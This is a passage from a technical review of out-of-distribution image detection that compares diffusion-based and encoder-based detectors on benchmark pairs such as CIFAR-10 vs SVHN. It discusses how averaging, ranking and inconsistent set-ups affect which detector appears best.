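In the left column, the denoiser is wrong for the OOD data, which adds 0.45 to the error. But narrow data is so much easier to denoise that the total error is only 1.25, compared with 2.00 on the data the denoiser was made for. The pair is therefore inverted, and with many independent pixels of this kind, the AUROC would approach 0. In the right column, both terms are positive, so the gap must be too. Since CIFAR-10 has more variance than SVHN, the example also reproduces the direction of the well-known failure.

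Real networks behave the same way. Using the denoising error alone, Javid and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.148 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.122 on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, but 0.993 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10. To estimate the two terms for the inverted pairs, they used a second denoiser trained on SVHN. House numbers were much easier to denoise than photographs, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage, depending on the noise level. The two estimated terms added up to within 8.3% of the observed gap, so trained denoisers seem to approximate ideal ones well enough.

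This contradicts an argument in the earlier paper on EigenScore. Shoushtari and colleagues conclude from a related formula that a denoiser's error must be larger on average for OOD images than for ID images. But they establish only that, on OOD images, the ID denoiser does no better than a denoiser made for those images. The left column above is consistent with this, with errors of 1.25 for the ID denoiser and 0.80 for the other. A detector, however, has to compare 1.25 with 2.00, the ID denoiser's error on ID images, and the inequality doesn't cover that comparison. The DUO paper, which shares an author with the EigenScore paper, partly corrects it.

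EigenScore uses the covariance rather than the error, and the covariance can remain useful when the error fails. Suppose that every ID pixel is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and every OOD pixel is 0. Under heavy noise, the denoiser cannot distinguish between the two ID values, so it outputs a value close to 0. That is nearly right for OOD pixels and wrong by about 1 for ID pixels, so the error ranks the two datasets in the wrong order. The uncertainty between −1 and +1 is greatest when the noisy value is near 0, which happens more often for OOD pixels. A score based on uncertainty therefore ranks the two datasets correctly on average. Javid and colleagues prove this for ID data on two parallel planes with the OOD data midway between them.

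However, the repair depends on the shape of the ID data. In the example of the wide and narrow datasets, when the wide dataset is the ID data, the uncertainty about the clean value is exactly 2 for every noisy value. EigenScore would therefore give every image the same OOD score, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

The decomposition applies to the squared error after a single denoising step. DDPM-OOD, which restores images over many steps and compares them differently, scores 0.944 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN in the same table, so a detector based on restoring images can still work when those images are easy. The estimates for real networks also cover only the two most strongly inverted pairs. They explain convincingly why SVHN is a difficult case, but SVHN may be an unusually simple dataset.

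### What the repair costs on other pairs

DUO's second signal corrects the inversion on SVHN. The next table gives the AUROC for each signal alone, for the two signals weighted equally, and for the weight $\gamma$ that DUO selected automatically.

| ID vs OOD | Sensitivity alone | Denoising error alone | Equal weights | DUO's own weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.988 | 0.148 | 0.956 | 0.986 |
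| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.899 | 0.122 | 0.679 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.800 | 0.827 | 0.918 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | 0.501 | 0.697 | 0.614 | 0.544 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.861 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, different signals work best for the two OOD datasets. Sensitivity is the best detector of SVHN's house numbers but is useless for CelebA's faces. The denoising error does moderately well on faces but tends to rank house numbers as more in-distribution than CIFAR-100 images. The decomposition therefore does not explain DUO's poor result on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA. The denoising error alone would have scored higher on that pair, and the loss comes from adding sensitivity to handle pairs such as CIFAR-100 vs SVHN.

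A user must choose one weight without knowing which kind of image will arrive. DUO chooses it by using rotated and flipped ID images as stand-ins for OOD data. For CIFAR-100, rotating and flipping raised the average sensitivity by 1.27 standard deviations but the average denoising error by only 0.15, so DUO gave the denoising error a weight of 0.318. An upside-down photograph is about as hard to denoise as an upright one, so this test is unlikely to reveal that the denoising error could help with faces.

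Javid and colleagues also tried choosing the intermediate layer and the noise levels using real OOD images, which came from CelebA for the CIFAR networks. The AUROC rose from 0.544 to 0.769 on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, but fell slightly on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, from 0.839 to 0.817, and on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, from 0.657 to 0.645. The mean over the twelve pairs rose to 0.920. Comparing this variant with other methods would be unfair because its settings were chosen using face images, but the results suggest that a developer who looks at one pair while making choices can easily improve performance on that pair alone.

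The AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA is also very sensitive to details that hardly affect the mean. Using two noise levels instead of three lowered the mean from 0.897 to 0.887, but the AUROC on this pair fell from 0.544 to 0.457. Using 48 random directions instead of 32 raised it to 0.573. A stable mean is therefore weak evidence that the result on a particular pair is stable.

### Pairs outside the benchmark

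Javid and colleagues also tested several detectors on other datasets. FFHQ contains human faces and AFHQ contains animal faces. Both are used here at 256×256 pixels, the same size as the microscopy images. ImageNet-64 is ImageNet reduced to 64×64. A dash means the comparison leaves out that detector.

| ID vs OOD | DDPM-OOD | LMD | DiffPath | GEPC | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
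| CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.993 | 0.634 | 0.899 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.995 | 0.629 | 0.755 | 0.855 |
| FFHQ vs AFHQ | – | 0.485 | 0.593 | 0.818 | 0.532 | 0.999 |
| FFHQ vs microscopy | – | 0.552 | 0.998 | 0.834 | 0.899 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-64 vs SVHN | 0.208 | 0.901 | 0.753 | – | 0.755 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet-64 vs Textures | 0.570 | 0.486 | 0.699 | – | 0.709 | 0.813 |

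The older detectors transfer badly. DDPM-OOD scored 0.944 on house numbers with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, but it scores 0.208 with ImageNet-64 as the ID data. LMD and EigenScore separated CelebA's faces from CIFAR-10 with AUROCs of 0.886 and 0.965, but both are close to chance at separating human faces from animal faces. DiffPath detects TinyImageNet almost perfectly but scores 0.554 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, which is puzzling if both are near pairs. Resizing may account for part of the difference, because TinyImageNet images have to be shrunk to 32×32 and CIFAR-100 images don't.

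DUO is the best evidence so far that a detector's success can carry over. It stays above 0.81 on all six of these pairs, and its developers used no OOD images to set it up. But they changed the number of random directions and the candidate noise levels for the larger images, and they chose the pairs. Its worst results are on pairs of familiar datasets, CIFAR-100 vs CelebA and CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, so new pairs can look easier than the old ones.

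*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier proof that no OOD score can work on every pair if it gives the same value to different ID images. Suppose that photographs of horses and photographs of lorries have the same distribution of scores. A source that supplies more horses and fewer lorries than the ID data then produces the same scores overall, so the AUROC is 0.5. Jaziri and colleagues conclude that a detector should report several numbers for each image.

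The proof rules out a guarantee against every possible source, but it has little bearing on pairs like CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, because the undetectable sources it constructs consist of ordinary ID images in different proportions. A user would seldom want a detector to flag a normal photograph of a horse because horses have become more common. The theorem leaves open whether one number could be enough for datasets that show visibly different things.

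### Features learned from other images

In May 2026, Barkley and colleagues reported much higher figures on the nine pairs with a much simpler detector. They pass each image through an encoder that other researchers trained, and leave the encoder unchanged. They then compute a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean for all ID training images instead of one per class, so the detector needs no labels for the ID data. The encoders come from the DINO family, which learns from unlabelled images. The letters S, B and L stand for small, base and large networks.

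| Encoder | Mean over nine pairs | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1, B | 0.961 | 0.761 | 0.895 |
| DINOv2, B | 0.975 | 0.829 | 0.952 |
| DINOv3, S | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.864 |
| DINOv3, B | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.923 |
| DINOv3, L | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.970 |

Among the diffusion detectors in the same comparison, the method of Mahmood and colleagues has the highest mean, 0.928, but it scores only 0.615 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. The pretrained features make the largest difference on that near pair. Barkley and colleagues reduced all the images to 32×32 before enlarging them to the size the encoders expect, so that traces of resizing would not make the task too easy.

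Even with these encoders, success on one pair is a poor guide to success on another. DINOv1's features separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better than from SVHN (house numbers), although CIFAR-100 is usually considered the nearer and harder dataset. As DINOv3 grows from small to large, the AUROC rises from 0.864 to 0.970 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 but falls from 0.997 to 0.983 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Across the five encoders, the rank correlation between the two pairs is −0.3. Choosing an encoder by the well-known SVHN pair alone would select the one that does worst on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

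Comparing these figures with DUO's or DiffPath's doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the encoders behind these figures learned from far more images. *The Signal in the Noise* lists CIFAR-10's training set as 50,000 images. The DINOv3 files that Barkley and colleagues used are named after a collection of 1,689 million, more than 30,000 times as many. A collection that large probably includes many faces, street signs and house numbers. The Gaussian was fitted only to features of ID images, but the encoder had already learned to tell most kinds of photograph apart, possibly including those in the OOD dataset.

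Using DINOv3 changes what AUROC measures on the nine pairs. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 has to learn which differences matter from those images alone, and its AUROC measures how well it does so. With DINOv3, much of that learning has already happened in pretraining, so the AUROC mostly measures whether the encoder's features separate the two datasets. The result of 0.990 shows that a detector can separate these pairs without labels or a separate set of OOD examples, so other detectors' low scores can't be explained by the pairs being impossible to separate. However, it doesn't show that a model could score as high by learning from the ID images alone.

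For someone who wants a working detector, the extra training data helps and has no obvious drawback, as long as the images resemble those the encoder learned from. But on Ding and colleagues' tissue images, features learned from ordinary photographs did much worse than those learned from tissue.

Barkley and colleagues also compared the Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate detector, which trains a small diffusion model on the features and applies SCOPED's ratio to it. They used 200 ImageNet classes as the ID data and two OOD datasets of similar photographs, SSB-hard and NINCO. The table gives mean AUROCs over the two pairs.

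| Encoder | Mahalanobis distance | SCOPED's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, S | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| DINOv3, B | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| DINOv3, L | 0.887 | 0.882 |

Moving from the small to the large encoder improves either detector by at least 0.18, while the two detectors differ by 0.093 with the small encoder and 0.005 with the large one. The researchers argue that the detector matters less as features improve. Ding and colleagues also found that the encoder made more difference than the choice between likelihood and nearest neighbours. A developer could therefore raise a detector's results on all the familiar pairs by replacing its encoder, without improving the scoring rule.

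The nine pairs are now too easy to test such features properly. With the base version of DINOv3, seven of the nine AUROCs are 0.997 or higher, so a better detector could barely improve on them. An earlier Mahalanobis detector was also nearly perfect on the usual pairs but failed on Omniglot vs FashionMNIST in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. That detector used features from a classifier trained on the ID data, and DINOv3's features may well do better. But Barkley and colleagues' image tests contain only photographs, so the new features have yet to be tested on handwritten characters and clothing on blank backgrounds.

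## Can easy and hard pairs be combined into one ranking?

A detector can have a mean AUROC of 0.5, the same as random scores, even when it separates each pair almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues found that the plain likelihood scored 0.98 on CelebA vs LSUN and 0.02 on CelebA vs SVHN. These average 0.50 because the likelihood puts the second pair in the wrong order. *Resultant* (2024) reports a similar spread for a VAE trained on CelebA and tested on nine OOD sets. The likelihood's AUROC ranged from 0.012 on single-colour images to 1.00 on random noise, with a mean of 0.486.

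Chen and colleagues use their example to argue for averaging. A paper that tested only CelebA vs LSUN would make the likelihood look excellent, while an average would also reflect its failure on SVHN. They also think raising an average is more useful than improving the score on a single pair from 0.991 to 0.992. Both points are fair, but they are reasons to test many pairs, which doesn't require reducing the results to one number.

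For pairs with the same ID data and the same detector, the mean has a clear meaning. If $A_p$ is the AUROC on pair $p$ and $w_p$ is the share of OOD images that come from that pair's OOD dataset, then pooling all the OOD images gives an AUROC of exactly

$$A = \sum_p w_p A_p$$

The plain mean sets every $w_p$ to $1/n$. A user who expected twice as many faces as house numbers could double the weight on faces. No such pooled test exists across different ID datasets, because nobody compares the scores of a CIFAR-10 detector with those of an SVHN detector. The weights then depend only on which datasets the benchmark's designers happened to include.

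### How a few pairs settle the order

The difference between two detectors' means is the average of their differences on each pair, so pairs on which all detectors do well hardly affect the order. In the twelve-pair results that Javid and colleagues published for seven diffusion detectors, the AUROCs lie within 0.152 of one another on each of the three pairs with CelebA as the ID data, but range from 0.328 to 0.996 on SVHN vs CelebA. That pair alone can move a detector's mean by 0.668/12, or 0.056, slightly more than the gap between second and fifth place.

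EigenScore is second with a mean of 0.838, and DDPM-OOD is third with 0.817. Without the two pairs that set CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against each other, DDPM-OOD leads by 0.873 to 0.854. Most of this change comes from CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where EigenScore scores 0.880 and DDPM-OOD 0.618. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) deliberately excludes CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 from its tests, and Serrà and colleagues had already warned that the two datasets overlap. Two research groups could therefore choose different lists of pairs for good reasons and name different winners.

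DiffPath's rank depends on its result for SVHN vs CelebA. Its mean is 0.784, below DDPM-OOD's 0.817, but without that pair it leads by 0.825 to 0.801. Using the 0.979 that Rouzoumka and colleagues list for the pair would raise DiffPath's mean to 0.838 and move it from fifth place to level with EigenScore.

The next table compares the mean with three other summaries of the same results. The last column compares each detector with the other six on all twelve pairs, for 72 comparisons per detector, and counts a tie as half a win.

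| Detector | Mean | Median | Worst pair | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.990 | 0.544 | 61.5 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.884 | 0.427 | 42 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.925 | 0.462 | 40.5 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 0.866 | 0.427 | 29 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.886 | 0.328 | 40 |
| LMD | 0.771 | 0.801 | 0.569 | 24 |
| SCOPED | 0.756 | 0.811 | 0.446 | 15 |

DUO ranks first on every measure except the worst pair. EigenScore ranks second by the mean and by comparisons won, while DDPM-OOD ranks second by the median. GEPC and DiffPath have the same mean, but DiffPath is ahead on eight of the twelve pairs. DiffPath and EigenScore are each ahead on six pairs, although DiffPath's mean is 0.054 lower.

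Using the median instead limits the effect of one odd result, but it also hides DDPM-OOD's four pairs below 0.65. Ranking by the worst pair seems sensible where safety matters, and it puts LMD first of the seven, but it can favor a detector that is mediocre on every pair when most detectors invert at least one. Random scores would get about 0.5 on their worst pair, which is higher than the worst-pair scores of five of the seven detectors.

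The AUROC scale adds a further difficulty. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises a mean slightly more than going from 0.99 to 0.999. Yet the first change leaves a useless detector useless, while the second cuts the number of wrongly ordered comparisons by a factor of ten. If the scores in both datasets followed Gaussians with equal variance, the distance between their means, in standard deviations, would be

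$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. On this scale, the first change is worth 0.04 and the second 1.08. Averaging $d$ instead of the AUROC would give easy pairs much more influence, but it breaks down when a detector has a perfect score, because $d$ is then infinite. It would also magnify noise. With 500 images on each side, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.99 is about 0.003. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, a benchmark and code library, take the opposite view and regard a rise from 0.992 to 0.994 as no longer valuable. With test sets as small as Javid and colleagues', nobody could reliably detect such a rise anyway.

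### Sixteen pairs without a consistent winner

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested whether any detector stays ahead when all use the same pairs and training procedure. Their evidence concerns classifiers, not generative models. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN and applied four scores: the highest label probability (MSP), ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance, and their own Pairwise OOD Detection (POD). For each class, POD averages the squared distances between a test image's features and those of 20 training images, then uses the smallest average. They tuned none of the scores on OOD images.

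No score beat another on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis and ODIN each beat MSP on 14, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training images.

| Training images | Pairs won by Mahalanobis | Pairs won by ODIN | Mean AUROC, Mahalanobis | Mean AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 4 | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| One tenth | 3 | 13 | 0.776 | 0.778 |

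Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix that the Mahalanobis distance requires. A ResNet-34 normally computes 512 features per image, so the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, which must be estimated from only 5,000 images when a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is used. POD, which needs no covariance matrix, beat Mahalanobis on 4 pairs with the full training set and on 10 with the reduced one.

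Wins and means also differ in the bottom row, where ODIN won 13 of the 16 pairs but the means are practically equal. Mahalanobis made up the difference on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN (0.897 to 0.555) and CIFAR-100 vs SVHN (0.823 to 0.528). Six of ODIN's wins were on pairs with SVHN as the ID data, each by at most 0.012. Whether ODIN is better with little data depends on whether one prefers many small advantages or a few large ones. Similarly, with the diffusion models of Dauncey and colleagues, the gradient score and the typicality test each won half the pairs, and most of the gradient score's lead in the mean came from GTSRB vs SVHN.

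Tajwar and colleagues constructed two toy datasets of points on a plane to show that such reversals are not just accidents of implementation. In the first, the two ID classes form clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points lie around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier's boundary runs between the two classes, and the OOD points are further from it than any ID point. The classifier is therefore more confident about the OOD points than about the ID points, and MSP has an AUROC of 0. The distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1, because the OOD points are far from all the training points.

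In the second dataset, each class forms a ring, and the OOD points lie between the two rings, close to the boundary. The classifier is uncertain about them, so MSP now has an AUROC of 1. But one class also includes a few outliers near the OOD points. Because of these outliers, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point gives the OOD points low OOD scores, and its AUROC falls to 0.325.

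The two toy datasets prove that the order of two particular scores can flip. They are weaker evidence that distance-based and probability-based detectors must each win on different datasets, because a better-chosen distance can work on both. POD's rule scores 1.0 on the second dataset because it averages over a whole class, which reduces the effect of the few outliers. The same rule would also succeed on the first, where the OOD points are far from both classes.

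Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a more general argument. Let $S$ be a sample of $n$ ID training examples, and let $\mathbf{A}(S)$ be the ranking of images that an algorithm learns from it. They call OOD detection learnable under AUROC if some algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathrm{AUC}(r; D) - \mathrm{AUC}(\mathbf{A}(S); D)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

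for every combination $D$ of ID and OOD data in a given family, with $\epsilon(n)$ shrinking to zero as $n$ grows. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rankings the algorithm can choose from. The first term is the best AUROC that any of them could reach on $D$, so the algorithm has to approach the result of someone who already knows the OOD data. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for the family of all combinations. Under some conditions it remains impossible even when the ID and OOD data do not overlap. Detection becomes learnable for narrower families, including images whose content and style both differ clearly from the ID data. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work universally.

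This is a good reason to treat near and far pairs as separate problems. But a benchmark won't necessarily produce a mixed result, because a detector can beat all its rivals on a fixed list of pairs without coming close to the best possible ranking on each.

### Sorting pairs by difficulty

Papers that separate the problems usually report one mean for near pairs and another for far pairs. In OpenOOD, which mostly evaluates classifier-based detectors, near datasets differ from the ID data only in what the images show, while far datasets also differ obviously in style. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the near datasets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones are MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures and Places365, a collection of scenes. OpenOOD excludes 1,207 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images because they overlap with CIFAR-10's classes.

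Benchmark designers assign these labels by judgement. With MNIST as the ID data, OpenOOD counts FashionMNIST as near because the backgrounds are similar, although the images show clothes instead of digits. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) object in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that "near" and "far" are not based on any model-independent measure.

Pairs with the same label can also give very different results. On the four near pairs that Javid and colleagues report separately, DiffPath is close to chance at telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart and almost perfect at telling either of them from TinyImageNet. Its average over the four pairs is 0.754, which misleadingly suggests that it is moderately good at detecting near OOD data in general.

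Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, a study of classifiers that they revised in 2026, replace judgement with a measurement. They pass the images of each dataset through CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and compute four distances between the ID and OOD datasets. One is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the two sets of features:

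$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The second compares the two sets of features without summarising them by a mean and covariance. The third measures the angle between each OOD image and the nearest class average, and the fourth measures how well the images match text descriptions of the ID classes. A clustering algorithm then sorts the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups.

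Under this scheme, SVHN is mid for CIFAR-10 but far for TinyImageNet, so the label describes the pair, not the OOD dataset alone. Three versions of CLIP produced similar rankings of the datasets on three of the four distances, with rank correlations of at least 0.83, but the text-based distance was unstable. The number of groups is less certain, because the same rule gave three groups for the smaller datasets and two for ImageNet.

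For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, dividing the datasets into near and far left eight scores statistically tied for first on far data. When a middle group was added, one score led on mid data and two others tied for first on far data. On convolutional networks, scores based on the classifier's outputs, such as the energy score, did best on near data, but scores based on the geometry of the features became the best as the distance grew. A single mean would mix these results and depend on how many datasets from each group the benchmark included.

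For generative models, the distance between two datasets is a poor guide to how hard they are to tell apart. CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is a far pair, but plain likelihood almost always scores SVHN images as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. In Javid and colleagues' results, the seven diffusion detectors average 0.619 on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA and 0.666 on the nearer pair, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

Shared content can explain only a little of that low figure. Tajwar and colleagues excluded CIFAR-100 vs CelebA because CIFAR-100 has classes showing people, including faces, but these are only 5 of its 100 classes. If all the images in those classes were indistinguishable from CelebA's, a detector would have to guess on 5% of the comparisons but could still get the rest right, for an AUROC of 0.975.

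Dividing pairs by which dataset is simpler suits likelihoods better. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) separates pairs with simpler OOD images from pairs with more complex ones. With a Glow trained on SVHN, its detector, KLODS, scored at least 0.988 on all four of the more complex OOD datasets. On CelebA it reached 1.000, compared with 0.831 for the baseline. On OOD images simpler than SVHN, the two detectors were about equal, for example 0.822 against 0.814 on a low-contrast version of CelebA. KLODS's average lead therefore depends on how many complex datasets the benchmark contains.

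Correcting each AUROC for the best result possible on that pair helps little. Under Chen and colleagues' admission rule, a classifier trained on both datasets scores at least 0.999 on every admitted pair, so dividing by that ceiling would change almost nothing. A linear classifier on fixed features, like the oracle of Li and colleagues, gives lower ceilings, but they depend on the encoder. Both kinds of ceiling measure how separable the datasets are after training on both, whereas a detector is trained on only one.

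### Harder pairs made on purpose

When a pair is too easy to show which good detectors are better, another option is to replace it. Mukhoti and colleagues note that a vision transformer already scored above 0.995 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and about 0.96 on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. They produce OOD images from the ID data alone using a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

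They first separate how an image looks from what it means. Near OOD images look like the ID data but belong to none of its classes, while "shifted" images look different but keep their class. To make near images, the generator minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{near}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPIPS}} - \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPIPS}}$ measures how different the image looks from ID images, using another network's features. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$ measures how much the predictions of a set of trained classifiers differ, which the researchers take as a sign that the image belongs to none of their classes. The weights $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_s$ balance the terms. For shifted images, the last two terms change sign.

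Strong classifier-based detectors consistently did worse on these generated images than on the standard pairs, which leaves room to measure improvement. Models that did better on the generated images also tended to do better on the standard pairs. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that testers might not need a separate OOD dataset.

The two studies compare different things, which may explain why this agreement seems to contradict Tajwar and colleagues. Mukhoti and colleagues include different networks, such as a large pretrained transformer, and these may differ enough in quality for the difference to show on any test. Tajwar and colleagues apply different scores to the same kind of network, where the gaps are smaller and easier to reverse.

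The generated images would need a separate check when used to test generative detectors. A GAN may leave traces in its images that affect a likelihood or denoising error, whatever the images show. The generator also learns to make classifiers disagree about its near images, which should favour detectors that treat such disagreement as a sign of OOD data.

### Ranks and what they discard

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid averaging performance figures at all. Their main metrics measure how errors accumulate as a user accepts more images, and the typical size of these figures differs greatly between datasets. They therefore rank the scores within each test and compare average ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would by chance. With $k$ detectors, $N$ tests and average ranks $\bar{R}_j$, its statistic is

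$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar{R}_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

If the test finds a difference, Conover's procedure compares the detectors two at a time. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then look for cliques, groups of detectors in which no two differ significantly, and report the leading cliques instead of a single winner.

Applying the same method to the seven diffusion detectors gives the following average ranks.

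| | DUO | EigenScore | DDPM-OOD | DiffPath | GEPC | LMD | SCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 1.88 | 3.50 | 3.63 | 3.67 | 4.58 | 5.00 | 5.75 |

These ranks contain the same information as the comparisons won, since each extra twelve wins improves the average rank by one. The Friedman statistic is 24.2, well above the 12.6 needed for significance at the 5% level. Under Conover's procedure, two average ranks must differ by about 1.49 to be significantly different, so DUO is significantly ahead of all the others, but no two of EigenScore, DDPM-OOD, DiffPath and GEPC differ significantly. This evidence therefore doesn't determine which detector is second, although the means seemed to.

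Ranks don't reflect the size of each difference. DDPM-OOD's lead over EigenScore on SVHN vs CelebA (0.996 to 0.994) counts as much as EigenScore's lead on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 (0.880 to 0.618). Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn of the same problem with a related test that they use to compare ways of choosing a detector. A method with small gains in most cases and large losses in a few can pass the test despite a worse mean, so the result is a poor guide for someone who cares mainly about rare, severe failures.

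Unlike a mean AUROC, an average rank also depends on which other detectors are in the table. Removing LMD, which is in sixth place, makes DiffPath's average rank 3.25 and DDPM-OOD's 3.38, so the two change places even though their AUROCs stay the same.

Testing many detectors two at a time also produces false differences. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare 22 scores, which makes 231 comparisons. At the 5% level, about twelve would appear significant by chance if the scores were all equally good. When they applied a stricter correction, every score in a leading clique stayed there, but some scores they had left out might belong there too.

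A harder problem is that the Friedman test treats the twelve pairs as independent, although three pairs share each ID dataset and most of the detectors use the same trained network for all three. A cautious alternative is to average each detector's AUROC over the three pairs and rank the detectors once per ID dataset. DUO then comes first on CelebA, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and second to DiffPath on CIFAR-100 (0.680 against 0.695). With four sets of ranks, the Friedman statistic falls to 9.9, below the 12.6 needed for significance. Four ID datasets are too few to establish even that the seven detectors differ, although DUO's lead on three of them is probably not an accident. Training on more ID datasets would fix this, but adding OOD datasets to the same four networks would not.

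## Do the tables compare detectors or set-ups?

The rankings of the seven diffusion detectors rely on AUROCs that Javid and colleagues published. Other papers give very different AUROCs for the same detectors on the same pairs. WAIC, which penalises images on which several trained models disagree, is an extreme case. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Choi and colleagues reported 1.00 with Glow, Javid and colleagues list 0.760, also with Glow, and Ren and colleagues obtained 0.146 with PixelCNN++.

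In *GEPC*, Rouzoumka and colleagues collected AUROCs from earlier papers and added their own for GEPC. The table compares these AUROCs with those in the DUO paper. DoS, which is related to the typicality test, measures how common a model's outputs for an image are among ID images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN: *GEPC* | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN: DUO paper | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA: *GEPC* | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA: DUO paper |
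|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 0.955 | 0.752 | 0.995 | 0.456 |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.469 |
| WAIC | 0.143 | 0.760 | 0.928 | 0.469 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.390 | 0.944 | 0.659 | 0.642 |
| LMD | 0.992 | 0.821 | 0.557 | 0.834 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.729 | 0.897 | 0.885 |
| SCOPED | 0.814 | 0.658 | 0.940 | 0.850 |
| GEPC | 0.842 | 0.750 | 0.999 | 0.935 |

The rank correlation between the two papers is −0.05 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.15 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, so a detector's rank in one table barely predicts its rank in the other. Sampling error is far too small to explain this. Averaging over pairs hides much of the disagreement. LMD's mean over the nine shared pairs differs by only 0.052 between the papers (0.868 in *GEPC* and 0.816 in the DUO paper), because its lower result on SVHN and its higher one on CelebA partly cancel.

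Some of WAIC's variation could come from the units used for log-likelihood. WAIC subtracts a variance from a mean, and changing the units multiplies the mean by a constant but the variance by that constant squared. Suppose that five models' log-likelihoods for a house number have a standard deviation of 60 nats, while those for a CIFAR-10 photograph hardly vary. The variance of 3,600 is larger than the house number's advantage of about 2,290 nats in the first Glow experiment, so WAIC ranks the two images correctly. In bits per dimension, the variance is only 0.0008 and the advantage is 1.075, so WAIC practically equals the plain likelihood and ranks them the wrong way round. It isn't clear whether this accounts for any of the published figures, but a table row labelled "WAIC" doesn't fully specify a detector if the units are missing.

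### Which network produced the score?

A diffusion detector's results also depend on the images its network was trained on. *GEPC* separates methods that train a model for each ID dataset from methods that share one network trained on CelebA. The second group includes the diffusion model's plain likelihood, the complexity score, MSMA (the method of Mahmood and colleagues), DDPM-OOD and LMD. Three months later, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, reprinted the figures for these five methods but described them as specific to each ID dataset.

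Simple arithmetic helps to decide between the two labels. Suppose that one network serves every pair and that nothing in the score depends on the ID data. Each image then has the same score in A vs B as in B vs A. Swapping the datasets reverses the outcome of every comparison, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(A \text{ vs } B) + \mathrm{AUROC}(B \text{ vs } A) = 1$$

The table gives this sum for the published figures. It leaves out MSMA, which fits a density to the ID images, so the rule may not hold for it.

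| Datasets | Plain likelihood | Complexity score | DDPM-OOD | LMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 1.081 | 1.001 | 1.341 | 1.911 |
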